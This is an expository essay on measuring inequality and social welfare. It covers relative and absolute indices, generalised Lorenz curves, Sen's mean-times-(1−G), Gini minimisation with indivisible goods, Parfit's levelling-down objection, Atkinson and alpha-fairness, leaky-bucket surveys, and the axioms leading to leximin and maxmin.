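When the mean varies, the choice between relative and absolute measures is partly political. In 1976, Serge-Christophe Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute measures "leftist". Subramanian (2014), in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, gives examples that are problematic for both. If two people go from (0, 1) to (0, 100), the richer person takes the entire gain, but every relative index stays the same. If they go from (1, 100) to (2, 105), the poorer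 person's amount doubles, but five of the six new units go to the richer person. The Gini index falls from 0.490 to 0.481, while the standard deviation rises from 49.5 to 51.5.

Absolute indices have the opposite weakness. They give the same score to (0, 1) and (99, 100), although one person has nothing in the first allocation and the two people have almost equal amounts in the second.

Kolm suggested "centrist" indices, which rise when everyone's amount grows in the same proportion and fall when everyone receives the same additional amount. One example is Manfred Krtscha's index, the coefficient of variation times the standard deviation, which equals the variance divided by the mean. It is 0.17 for (1, 2), 1.67 for (10, 20) and 0.02 for (11, 12). Subramanian notes that economists rarely use such measures on real data.

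The choice between absolute and relative measures can reverse a conclusion about global inequality. *Revisiting the trends in global inequality*, a study of incomes since 1950, finds a robust rise in absolute inequality, but a robust fall in relative inequality after 2000, which the COVID crisis interrupted. According to UNU-WIDER, a United Nations institute for development economics, the dollar gaps between people grew almost continuously from 1950 to 2019, and only deep recessions temporarily reduced them.

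Neither relative nor absolute indices agree with maxmin in the table. The poorer person gains 9 units in one case and 10 in the other, but relative indices do not change in one of these cases and absolute indices do not change in the other. A centrist index also conflicts with maxmin over (1, 1) and (2, 10), because any index that is zero for equal amounts and positive for unequal ones is higher for (2, 10).

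### Generalised Lorenz curves

A planner who adds up u(amount) for some increasing, concave u has no such difficulty, because a gain for anyone raises the sum. The ordinary Lorenz curve cannot show what such planners would choose when totals differ, since it records only shares. The generalised Lorenz curve multiplies it by the mean. At the fraction k/n of the population, its height is

(x₁ + … + xₖ) / n

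The curve therefore ends at the mean. For (1, 1) its heights are 0.5 and 1, and for (2, 10) they are 1 and 6.

One allocation is at least as good as another for every increasing concave u exactly when its generalised Lorenz curve is nowhere lower. For two groups of the same size, this means none of its running totals is lower. *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* (Trannoy and Weymark, 2007) names the result after Nanak Kakwani and Anthony Shorrocks, who published it in the 1980s, and traces the version for populations of equal size to a 1949 theorem by Tomić.

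The proof needs only one more step than the Hardy-Littlewood-Pólya theorem. Suppose every running total is at least as high in x as in y. Give the richest person in y whatever is missing from the total, so that the grand totals match. The earlier running totals of y do not change, so the new list majorizes x, and progressive transfers can turn it into x. The gift raises the sum because u is increasing, and the transfers cannot lower it because u is concave. For example, (1, 1) becomes (1, 11) after a gift of 10, and then (2, 10) after a transfer of 1. In the other direction, the functions that count each amount only up to a cap prove the result as before, since that argument never used the equality of the totals. (Adding a tiny multiple of the amount makes these functions strictly increasing.)

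With k = 1, the condition requires x₁ ≥ y₁, so such planners never unanimously prefer an allocation with a smaller minimum, however much the other people gain. For example, most planners would choose (0.9, 100, 100) over (1, 1, 1), but a planner who counts each amount only up to 1 scores the first at 2.9 and the second at 3.

A higher minimum does not guarantee unanimity, because the condition for k = n also requires the total to be at least as high. These two requirements are sufficient for two people but not for larger groups. The allocation (2, 2, 9) has both a higher minimum and a higher total than (1, 5, 6), but its two poorest people have 4 between them instead of 6. A planner who counts each person's amount only up to 5 therefore prefers (1, 5, 6), by 11 to 9.

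Every Pareto improvement passes the test, since it lowers no running total. Ordinary Lorenz curves may not rank it above the original allocation. Bellù and Liberati (2005) give an example in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training module for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Five people have incomes of (3, 6, 9, 12, 15), and the middle person gains 2. The share of income held by the two poorest falls from 20% to 19.1%, while the share held by the three poorest rises from 40% to 42.6%, so the Lorenz curves cross. The generalised curve is the same up to the second person and higher from the third onwards.

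The generalised Lorenz curve divides by n, so it can also compare populations of different sizes, but only by welfare per person. Trannoy and Weymark see this as a drawback. If a poor country's average income falls slightly while its population grows and income shares stay the same, its generalised Lorenz curve is lower, no matter how many people are added.

### Combining the mean with an inequality index

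Many analysts would still like to report average income and an inequality index and then combine the two. The best-known formula, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed, is

S = μ(1 − G)

The mean can be combined with the Gini index by multiplying it by one minus the index, which *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes as a mean adjusted for inequality. The score is 1 for (1, 1) and 6 × (1 − 0.333) = 4 for (2, 10), so (2, 10) ranks higher.

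Substituting the rank form of the Gini index shows why S rises after every Pareto improvement:

S = ((2n − 1)x₁ + (2n − 3)x₂ + … + 3xₙ₋₁ + xₙ) / n²

All the weights are positive, so a gain to anyone, even the richest person, raises the score. For three people, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

S is also the average of the smaller amount when two people are picked at random, allowing the same person twice. This is because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. For (2, 10), the four equally likely picks give 2, 2, 2 and 10, which average 4. Maxmin uses the smallest amount in the whole group, while Sen's formula averages the smaller amount over all pairs, so S can rise even when the poorest person loses. For example, moving from (2, 2) to (1, 9) raises S from 2 to 3.

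Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean does not work, because the score can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. The score for (1, 1, 1) is 1. Raising one person's amount to 10 raises the mean to 4 but the standard deviation to 4.24, so the score drops to about −0.24. Treating the mean and the inequality measure as separate goals also fails. Ogryczak, in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation*, points out that (0, 0) then counts as a defensible alternative to (2, 8), because it has less inequality.

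Ogryczak gives conditions under which the score μ − αρ is safe, where ρ is an inequality measure and α the weight on it. Safe means that neither a Pareto improvement nor a progressive transfer ever lowers the score. Three conditions apply to ρ itself:

- It is convex, so mixing two allocations never gives more inequality than the same mixture of their scores.
- It doubles when every amount doubles, and likewise for any other multiple.
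- It does not change when everyone receives the same extra amount.

The remaining condition limits the weight by requiring αρ to be no larger than the gap between the mean and the minimum for every allocation. This guarantees that the score never falls below the smallest amount.

This is enough because a Pareto improvement adds a list of gains to the original allocation, such as (0, 0, 9) to (1, 1, 1). Since ρ is convex and grows in proportion, the score of the new allocation is at least the original score plus the score of the gains. The score of the gains is at least their smallest entry, which is never negative, so the new score cannot be lower than the original. With the standard deviation at a weight of 1, however, the gains (0, 0, 9) have a score of 3 − 4.24 = −1.24, which brings the total below zero. For progressive transfers, convexity is sufficient, because a transfer mixes an allocation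 with a version in which donor and recipient have swapped places.

The table gives the largest safe weight for several measures. The score of (1, 1, 1) is always 1.

| Inequality measure | Largest safe weight | Score of (1, 1, 10) at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average gap (mean × Gini) | 1 | 2 |
| Mean deviation | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean minus the minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1/√(n − 1) | 1 |
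| Range | 1/n | 1 |

If the score subtracts half the average gap from the mean with a weight of 1, it is Sen's formula. If it subtracts the difference between the mean and the minimum with the same weight, it equals the minimum, so maxmin belongs to the same family. With the standard deviation, every Pareto improvement is guaranteed to raise the score only when the weight is below the limit. Ogryczak states that this also holds at the limit, but there (1, 1, 10) has the same score as (1, 1, 1).

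The limit on the standard deviation's weight also shrinks as the group grows. It is 0.71 for three people, 0.1 for 101 people and 0.001 for a million, at which point the score is little more than the mean. The variance has no safe weight, because it grows with the square of the amounts, so at any positive weight a large enough gain for one person lowers the mean minus the weighted variance.

Formulas that multiply the mean by a function of the Gini index can also fall after a Pareto improvement. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, tested several that economists had proposed. Three of them, μ(1 − G), log μ − G and μ/(1 + G), always rise after a Pareto improvement, but a fourth, μ(1 − G)/(1 + G), does not. If three people have incomes of 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500 and the richest gains 100, the fourth formula falls from 3,579 to 3,572, while Sen's μ(1 − G) rises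 from 3,778 to 3,789.

Their general test for a large population is that a 1% rise in the mean must offset a fall of at least 1% in 1 − G. Sen's formula meets this test exactly, so it gives the Gini index the most influence possible without sometimes lowering the score when the rich gain.

In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) discuss a 2019 model by Eisenhandler and Tzur that maximises the total times 1 − G. They observe that this amounts to an equal mix of total utility and a measure of equality, and ask why that mix should be suitable. Part of the answer is that a heavier weight on the gaps would not be safe in every population. A lighter weight would be equally safe, though, so choosing a weight within the limit is still a judgement about how much equality matters.

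Chen and Hooker's criticism of another common formula is harder to answer. The formula adds the total, weighted by 1 − λ, to 1 − G, weighted by λ, so it combines a quantity in units of utility with a pure number. With λ = 0.9 and amounts in dollars, (1, 1) scores 1.1 and (1, 3) scores 1.075, so a Pareto improvement lowers the score. In cents, the scores are 20.9 and 40.675, and the ranking reverses.

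*Fair Resource Allocation by Gini Index Minimization* (Ogryczak and Zalewski, 2019) keeps the Gini index as the only objective but shifts everyone's amount by the same constant before calculating it. With a suitable shift, minimising the index also favours larger amounts. For example, moving from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 2, 4) raises the ordinary index from 0.222 to 0.286. If 1.8 is first subtracted from every amount, the same move lowers the index from 2.22 to 1.25. (The index can exceed 1 because some of the shifted amounts are negative.) The suitable range of shifts depends on the feasible set, so no single shift works for every problem.

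### Minimising the Gini index with indivisible goods

The harm done by minimising the plain Gini index also depends on the feasible set. *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh, 2018) is about several people sharing items that cannot be split, where each person has their own utility for each item. The index measures inequality between the utilities that people get from the items they receive.

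Suppose there are two people and two items. The first person values the items at 1 and 2, and the second values them at 3 and 1. Giving each person their favourite produces utilities of (2, 3) and a Gini index of 0.1. Giving each person the other item produces utilities of (1, 1) and an index of 0. Both people are worse off in the second allocation, and each envies the other, but it is the only allocation that minimises the index. Minimising the Gini index can therefore conflict with Pareto efficiency.

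Minimising inequality can shrink both the worst-off person's value and the total by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose one person values two items at ε and 1 − ε, and another values them at 2 − ε and ε, for a small positive ε. The only allocation with the lowest Gini index gives each person a value of ε. Swapping the items gives them 1 − ε and 2 − ε. If ε is 0.01, minimising inequality leaves the worst-off person with 1/99 of what they would have after the swap, and the group with 1/149 of the total. Both fractions approach zero as ε does.

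If everyone values each item the same, every allocation that hands out all the items produces the same total utility. Nobody can then gain without someone else losing, so all these allocations are Pareto efficient, and choosing the one with the lowest Gini index no longer conflicts with efficiency.

Ties are a further problem. Aleksandrov and colleagues imagine three people who arrive at a car hire office with three cars left.

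| Utility of each car | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skoda | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Toyota | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Renault | 1 | 8 | 18 |

If Alice takes the Skoda, Bob the Renault and Carol the Toyota, everyone has a utility of 8. If Alice takes the Renault, Bob the Toyota and Carol the Skoda, everyone has a utility of 1. The Gini index is zero in both cases. The highest total, 28, comes from giving Alice the Toyota, Bob the Skoda and Carol the Renault. The paper mistakenly describes that allocation as best for the worst-off person too, but Alice would get only 3. Maxmin and the Gini index can both support the allocation that gives everyone 8, but only maxmin rules out the one that gives everyone 1.

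Aleksandrov and colleagues conclude that minimising inequality is not enough, and suggest choosing the allocation with the highest welfare, or the least envy, among those with the lowest index. This would settle the car example but not the example with ε, where the only allocation with the lowest index is the bad one.

In other problems, minimising the Gini index can be compatible with Pareto efficiency. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) considers where to put a facility on a line from 0 to 1 when everyone wants to be near it. A person's utility is 1 minus their distance from the facility. At least one of the locations that minimise the Gini index of utilities is always Pareto efficient, but others may not be. For example, if everyone lives in the same place, every location gives them equal utilities, including the one farthest from them.

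The result depends on measuring utility instead of distance. Suppose three people live at 1/2, one at 0 and one at 1. With a facility at 1/2, three people travel no distance and the other two travel 1/2, so the Gini index of the distances is 0.6. Moving the facility to 0 lowers the index to 0.32, although four of the five people now travel farther. The index falls because it divides by the average distance, which rises from 0.2 to 0.5. When the index is calculated from utilities, the same move raises it from 0.15 to 0.32.

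### Levelling down

An inequality index can also fall because someone loses and nobody gains. Bellù and Liberati take 2 units from the richest person in (3, 6, 9, 12, 15) and give them to no one. Everyone else then has a larger share of the smaller total, so the Lorenz curve rises. The Gini index falls from 0.267 to 0.242 and the variance from 18 to 13.84. Philosophers call such a change levelling down.

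In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit objected to the egalitarian view that inequality is bad in itself, and not just because of its effects. If that view is right, removing inequality must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when the only way to do it is to harm the better off. Blinding everyone who can see would then be in one respect a change for the better, since it would end the inequality between them and the blind. His objection was that many people find it hard to believe that a change can be better in any respect when it is better for nobody.

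Parfit offered an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how well off others are. In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down.

The usual way to express the priority view mathematically is a sum of u(amount), with u increasing and concave, because each person contributes to the sum separately. If u is the square root, raising someone from 5 to 6 adds 0.213 to the sum, whoever else is in the group. Under Sen's formula, the same gain adds 5/9 if the other two people have 10 and 20, but only 3/9 if they have 1 and 20. Sen's formula is egalitarian in the sense that the value of a person's gain depends on how they compare with others.

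Chen and Hooker, drawing on Parfit, argue that minimising inequality is not the same as maximising fairness. They object that an inequality measure can treat a redistribution among millionaires the same as one that helps the very poor. Maxmin gives the worst off complete priority and never favours levelling down, but it is indifferent to the richest person's loss in Bellù and Liberati's example, whereas leximin ranks the original allocation higher.

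Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several. Sen's formula multiplies a factor for equality, 1 − G, by a factor for prosperity, the mean. In the same example, the equality factor rises from 0.733 to 0.758 but the mean falls from 9 to 8.6, so the score falls from 6.6 to 6.52. An egalitarian who reasons this way would never recommend levelling down. This answers the worry that egalitarians must support harmful policies, but it does not answer Parfit's claim that the change was no better in any respect.

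Parfit's denial rests on the assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Larry Temkin, who defended egalitarianism in *Inequality* (1993), rejected this assumption. Suppose that sinners fare better than saints in the afterlife. Many people would think it better in one respect if the sinners fared worse, even if the saints gained nothing. Such cases are a good reason to doubt that the assumption always holds. They do not show that equality is an exception, because someone can believe that sinners deserve less and still see nothing good in levelling down people who have done no wrong.

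Other egalitarians object to inequality because it harms people, for instance by giving the rich power over the poor or damaging the self-respect of those with less. If taking 2 units from the richest person frees the others from domination, they gain something that a list of incomes omits, so the change is not levelling down. Egalitarians who reply this way give up the claim that inequality is bad apart from its effects, which is the only claim Parfit's objection applies to.

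Andrew Mason proposed in 2001 that equality has value only when it benefits someone. On this view, (1, 1) is in no respect better than (2, 10), because nobody has more in it, but (3, 3) is better in one respect, because the poorer person gains. This avoids the levelling-down objection, but no inequality index can express it. An index scores both (1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, whereas on Mason's view only the equality of (3, 3) has value in a comparison with (2, 10).

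## How much aversion to inequality turns a concave welfare function into maxmin?

A sum of an increasing, concave function u favours the poor more strongly when u flattens out more sharply. Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of such functions in which a single number, e, sets the degree of inequality aversion. The family ranges from the total, which ignores inequality, to maxmin.

### The Atkinson family

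The welfare of an allocation is

W = Σ xᵢ^(1−e) / (1 − e), or Σ log xᵢ when e = 1.

Giving an extra unit to someone who has x adds x^(−e) to the sum. At e = 0 every unit counts the same, so W is the total. At e = 1 a unit counts half as much for someone who has twice as much, and at e = 2 a quarter as much. Only ratios between amounts matter, so doubling everyone's amount never changes a ranking. When e is 1 or more, all the amounts have to be positive, because a person with nothing makes the sum minus infinity.

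W is hard to interpret on its own. For (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) at e = 2 it is −0.986. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, converted it into the equally distributed equivalent, the amount which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual allocation. If n people each have ξ, their welfare is nξ^(1−e)/(1 − e). Setting this equal to W and solving gives

ξ = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−e))^(1/(1−e)),

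or the geometric mean when e = 1. Atkinson's inequality index is the proportion by which the equivalent falls short of the mean:

A = 1 − ξ/μ

In the example the mean is 6, and at e = 1 the equivalent is 5.53. A planner with that degree of aversion would give up 7.8% of the total to have the rest shared equally.

| e | Equally distributed equivalent of (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
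| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.53 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 3.56 | 0.407 |
| 100 | 3.05 | 0.492 |
| No limit | 3 | 0.5 |

Since ξ = μ(1 − A), the mean and the index combine in the same way as in Sen's formula. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, uses this to calculate how much average income must grow to make up for a rise in the index. A rise from 0.25 to 0.30 requires growth of about 7%. Creedy regrets that the index is still used mostly by specialists, while public debate relies on the Gini index and hardly ever mentions the value judgements behind it.

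### From the total to the minimum

The equivalent approaches the smallest amount as e grows, because for any e above 1

x₁ ≤ ξ ≤ x₁ × n^(1/(e−1)).

The left side holds because the equivalent is a kind of average, which cannot be below the smallest amount. For the right side, the sum of the terms xᵢ^(1−e) is at least its first term, so their average is at least x₁^(1−e)/n. Raising both to the negative power 1/(1 − e) reverses the inequality and gives the upper limit. As e grows, n^(1/(e−1)) approaches 1, so the equivalent approaches x₁. For five people at e = 100, it is at most about 1.6% above the minimum.

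The allocations (2, 2, 20) and (1, 11, 12) both total 24. Maxmin favours the first, but the Gini index (0.5 against 0.306) and the variance (72 against 24.7) both favour the second.

| e | Equivalent of (2, 2, 20) | Equivalent of (1, 11, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5.92 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 4.31 | 5.09 |
| 1.67 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.21 | 1.32 |
| No limit | 2 | 1 |

At e = 1 the ranking follows the product of the entries, so (1, 11, 12), with product 132, beats (2, 2, 20), with product 80. At e = 2 it follows the sum of 1/x, where smaller is better, so (2, 2, 20), with sum 1.05, beats (1, 11, 12), with sum 1.17. The ranking switches near e = 1.67.

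Other pairs switch at other values. If the smallest amount in x is r times the smallest amount in y, the limits above guarantee that x wins once e exceeds

1 + log n / log r.

For the pair in the table, this bound is 2.58, well above the e at which the ranking actually switches. The bound is higher because it covers the worst case, in which everyone in x has only the minimum and everyone in y except the poorest person is enormously rich. For a million people, it is about 21 if the minimum in x is twice the minimum in y, and about 1,390 if the minimum in x is 1% higher. So no finite e ranks every pair the way maxmin does. Even at e = 10, the function ranks (1, 2, 2) above (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), which has the higher minimum.

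When two allocations have the same smallest amount, welfare with a large e ranks them as leximin does. Maxmin is indifferent between (1, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 9). At e = 2 the second has the higher welfare, but from e = 3 the first does, because the second person's loss of 1 then outweighs the third person's gain of 6. In general, equal amounts at the bottom cancel out of the sums, and the first difference above them determines the ranking once e is large enough. *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* traces this result to work in 1975 by Peter Hammond and others. It also shows that if welfare need not be a sum of separate contributions, extreme aversion leads to a broader class of rankings, all of which give priority to the worst off.

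### Alpha-fairness in networks

Network engineers call the same family alpha-fairness and write α instead of e. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) credits the functions to Atkinson and notes that maximising them gives the allocation that Mo and Walrand had defined for sharing bandwidth in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (2000). Mo and Walrand were looking for ways for computers to share a network fairly without help from the routers between them.

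They discuss a network with two links and three data flows. One flow crosses both links, and each of the others crosses only one. Suppose each link has a capacity of 12. If the long flow gives up a unit, each short flow can gain one. At the best allocation, a unit for the long flow must therefore be worth as much as a unit for both short flows together. If the long flow gets t, this means

t^(−α) = 2(12 − t)^(−α), or (12 − t)/t = 2^(1/α).

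| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4.97 | 7.03 | 19.03 |
| No limit | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Mo and Walrand saw a case for the equal rates that max-min fairness requires, but also a drawback, which is that the long flow then uses twice as much capacity as each of the others. Their parameter allows a compromise.

They also proved that, as α grows, the best allocation approaches the max-min fair one. Near any other allocation, some flow could gain by taking only from flows with higher rates. For large enough α, the value of that gain would exceed the combined losses, so the best allocation cannot stay near it. This result is stronger than showing that the equivalent approaches the minimum, which would not single out the max-min fair allocation. Mo and Walrand designed a procedure that approximates max-min fairness in this way, but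 considered it of more theoretical than practical interest, partly because the queues it produces vary in length.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (2009), by Tian Lan and colleagues, derives the family from more basic requirements. Lan's encyclopedia article *Fairness* (2019) lists them as continuity, homogeneity, saturation, partition and starvation. Partition makes it possible to calculate a system's fairness from the fairness of its parts. Starvation rules out measures that rate giving everything to one of two people as fairer than an equal split. The resulting measures combine a score for how evenly people share the total with a power of the total itself. Alpha-fairness is one such combination, and others ignore the total, as the Gini index does. Lan cautions that although engineers commonly say a larger α is fairer, it is unclear what it would mean for α = 3 to be fairer than α = 2.

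### Okun's leaky bucket

A 1975 thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun gives e a more concrete meaning. Money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and some is lost on the way, perhaps to administrative costs. Okun asked how much can leak before the transfer is no longer worth making.

If the giver has four times as much as the recipient, a unit is worth 4^(−e) times as much to the giver as to the recipient. A small transfer therefore improves welfare if more than that fraction of it reaches the recipient. The fraction is a quarter at e = 1, a sixteenth at e = 2 and about a millionth at e = 10. Under maxmin, any positive fraction is enough if the recipient is the worst-off person. Creedy calculates that a planner with e = 0.2 would accept losing only 13% of the transfer when the giver has twice as much.

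Larger transfers follow the same logic, but the value of a unit changes as the transfer proceeds. Suppose one person has 10 and another has 20. If the richer one loses a third and the poorer one gains a third, both end up with 13.33, and the total falls from 30 to 26.67. At e = 1 welfare falls, since the product drops from 200 to 178. At e = 2 the planner is indifferent, because 1/10 + 1/20 equals 2/13.33, and at any higher e welfare rises. Some economists hold that equal percentage transfers like this one always raise welfare, which requires an e above 2.

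### Estimates from surveys

Researchers have used the leaky bucket to measure people's aversion to inequality. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, surveyed students in Australia and Israel and found a median aversion between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the values economists usually assume. Someone with an aversion of 0.1 would reject a transfer from a person four times as rich if more than about 13% of it were lost, and someone with an aversion of 0.2 would reject it if more than about 24% were lost. *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets* objects that the experiment did not let the students perceive inequality as the Atkinson and Gini functions define it, and forced them to act as if they liked inequality.

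In other studies, people choose between whole societies, one with a higher average income and the other with less inequality. Swedish students who chose a society for an imaginary grandchild had a median e between 1 and 2, about ten times as high.

To find out whether the question or the respondents caused this gap, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, put both kinds of question to the same people. In 2006 they posted a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 Finns aged 18 to 75, and 45% replied. One question proposed a tax on people with more than €3,300 a month to help those with less than €800, and stated how much of every €100 would reach them. In the other, respondents imagined wage negotiations and chose between two sets of wages. In the more equal set, which matched actual Finnish wages, a low earner made €1,570 a month, a middle earner €2,340 and a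 high earner €3,480. Pirttilä and Uusitalo picked a value of e at random for each respondent and set the alternatives so that a person with that e would be indifferent.

| e | Arrives out of €100 | Support the transfer | Oppose it | Alternative wages (€) | Prefer the more equal wages | Prefer the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 30% | 36% | 1,045 / 2,580 / 6,371 | 72% | 8% |
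| 1 | €25 | 29% | 37% | 1,280 / 2,580 / 5,190 | 66% | 9% |
| 2 | €6 | 23% | 46% | 1,460 / 2,580 / 4,560 | 61% | 13% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 24% | 44% | 1,540 / 2,580 / 4,340 | 58% | 19% |

More people opposed the transfer than supported it even when half the money would reach the recipients, so the transfer question implies a median inequality aversion e below 0.5. Most people preferred the more equal wages in every version, so the wage question implies a median e above 3. Among those who opposed the transfer, 63% still chose the more equal wages. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that many Finns support a fair wage policy but not unconditional payments to people who don't work.

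The answers also depended little on the amount that arrived. Cutting it from €50 to €1.50 reduced support for the transfer by only six percentage points. Most respondents were probably judging the policy in general and paying little attention to the size of the leak, since otherwise the answers would imply that hardly anyone has an e between 0.5 and 3. The answers did predict opinions on taxes and unemployment benefits, so they measured something real, but probably not a precise e.

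*Inequality aversion for climate policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2021) reviews 24 studies with 435 estimates of e, some from surveys and some from tax systems and foreign aid. The estimates were usually between 1 and 2 in studies of a country's whole tax system or income distribution, and usually below 1 when an identifiable person or country had to pay. There was little support for values above 3. Del Campo and colleagues caution that estimates from existing policies assume that those policies reflect what people think is right. The usual range for national policies includes 1.67, so two planners with values of e in that range could disagree about whether (2, 2, 20) or (1, 11, 12) is better.

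### The route through rank weights

The Gini index leads to maxmin by a different route. John Weymark generalised the welfare function behind it by allowing any weights that never rise from poorer to richer people:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ, with a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₙ ≥ 0 and a total weight of 1.

A version that Weymark developed with David Donaldson sets all the weights with one number, δ. The weight of the person in position i, counting from the poorest, is

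aᵢ = ((n − i + 1)/n)^δ − ((n − i)/n)^δ.

All the weights are equal at δ = 1, and δ = 2 gives Sen's welfare function μ(1 − G). As δ grows, the weight moves to the poorest person, whose share of the weight is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^δ.

| δ | Weights (poorest, middle, richest) | Score of (2, 2, 20) | Score of (1, 11, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 4 | 5.56 |
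| 5 | 0.868, 0.128, 0.004 | 2.07 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 0.912, 0.086, 0.001 | 2.02 | 1.88 |
| No limit | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

The ranking switches near δ = 5.6, where the poorest of the three people has about 90% of the weight. Most of the French respondents whose weights Aymeric and Magdalou estimated had lower values of δ, so they would rank this pair as the Gini index does.

The two routes differ on when a "leaky bucket" transfer, which loses part of its amount on the way, is worth making. With the Gini weights for three people, a transfer from the richest to the poorest is justified if more than a fifth of it arrives, whatever the ratio between their amounts. In the Atkinson family, for a given aversion to inequality, the share that must arrive depends only on that ratio. In a survey of students, Amiel, Creedy and Hurn found that a Gini-based function generally fitted the answers better.

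### Hammond equity and leximin

Maxmin and leximin also follow from Peter Hammond's equity axiom, which concerns conflicts between two people. Suppose two allocations differ only in what two people get, and the same one of them is worse off in both. The axiom requires the allocation that is better for this person to be at least as good overall, however much the other one loses. For example, it requires (2, 3) to be at least as good as (1, 100), although one person gains only 1 unit and the other loses 97.

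Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies this axiom, symmetry and the strong Pareto principle, which counts every Pareto improvement as better. To see how a rule about two people can settle conflicts among many, compare (1, 100, 100) with (2, 2, 2):

1. Move the first two people to 1.2 and 1.8, which gives (1.2, 1.8, 100). By the axiom, this is at least as good as (1, 100, 100).
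2. Move the first and third people to 1.4 and 1.8, which gives (1.4, 1.8, 1.8). This is at least as good again.
3. Raise everyone to 2. This is a Pareto improvement, so (2, 2, 2) is better than (1, 100, 100).

The same steps work for any number of people. We find the first position at which two sorted lists differ and apply the axiom repeatedly. Each application reduces one richer person's level and gives the person at that position a small gain. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) shows more generally that several standards of equity extend to all choices once they are accepted for conflicts between two people.

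d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reached leximin from an assumption about what a planner can know. Suppose the planner can tell who is better off than whom, but cannot compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss. Suppose also that people who are indifferent between two options have no influence on the choice between them. Given symmetry, the strong Pareto principle and a standard independence condition, only two rules remain, leximin and its mirror image, which gives priority to the best off. Almost any concern for equity then excludes the second. If the planner can instead compare gains but not levels, the corresponding result is the simple total.

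Leximin has the technical drawback of being discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in an allocation can reverse its ranking against another. For every ε > 0, leximin ranks (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 3), but it ranks (1, 2) below (1, 3). No continuous welfare function can represent leximin, because one that scored (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 3) for every ε > 0 would have to score (1, 2) at least as high as (1, 3).

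No welfare function can represent leximin, even if the function is allowed to jump. For every real number a, leximin ranks (a, a + 2) above (a, a + 1), so the function would need a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of a could not overlap, because leximin ranks both allocations for a larger a above both for a smaller one. Each gap would contain a rational number, and there are too few rational numbers for every real number a to have a different one.

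*A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) shows that Hammond's axiom and symmetry lead to maxmin instead of leximin if the criterion must be continuous and the Pareto principle applies only when everyone gains. Maxmin avoids the sudden reversal by ranking (1, 2) and (1, 3) equally, even though the second is better for one person and worse for nobody.

### Can a tiny gain outweigh any loss?

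The usual objection to maxmin and leximin is that they let the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweigh any loss to everyone else. Bosmans and Ooghe compare (11, 11, 1000, 1000) with (10, 100, 1000, 1000). Both criteria prefer the first, although it gives one person only 1 unit more and another 89 fewer. The first is also less equal by the usual measures, with a Gini index of 0.489 against 0.459 and a higher coefficient of variation.

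Hammond replied in 1991 that the axiom is demanding only if differences in well-being are comparable between people. If an observer can tell only who is better off, it makes no sense to call one person's gain tiny and another's loss huge. This is a good defence when the amounts are levels of well-being on an uncertain scale, but a much weaker one for money, bandwidth or years of life, where the sizes of gains and losses are meaningful. D'Aspremont and Gevers also see little reason to allow comparisons of levels but not of gains once a planner can compare people at all.

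Bosmans and Ooghe offer a different defence, which starts from a milder axiom. It covers only cases in which one person is worst off and all the others have equal amounts. If the worst-off person gains, the others lose equally and the worst off stays behind, the change is at least as good. Such a change always reduces inequality by the Lorenz standard, so egalitarians can hardly object to it on grounds of equality. Yet with continuity, symmetry and the Pareto principle for gains to everyone, it still leads to maxmin. In their example, the argument runs as follows:

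1. Raise everyone in (10, 100, 1000, 1000) to get (10.2, 2000, 2000, 2000), which is better.
2. Apply the milder axiom to get (10.8, 10.9, 10.9, 10.9), which is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to get (11, 11, 1000, 1000), which is better again.

The proof depends on the second step, which reduces the total from about 6,010 to 43.5. The axiom looks mild because it considers only equality and accepts any loss of efficiency. Someone who cares about both would reject that step and therefore the proof. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, raises a related challenge by asking why a concern for both equality and efficiency should become a concern only for the very worst off.

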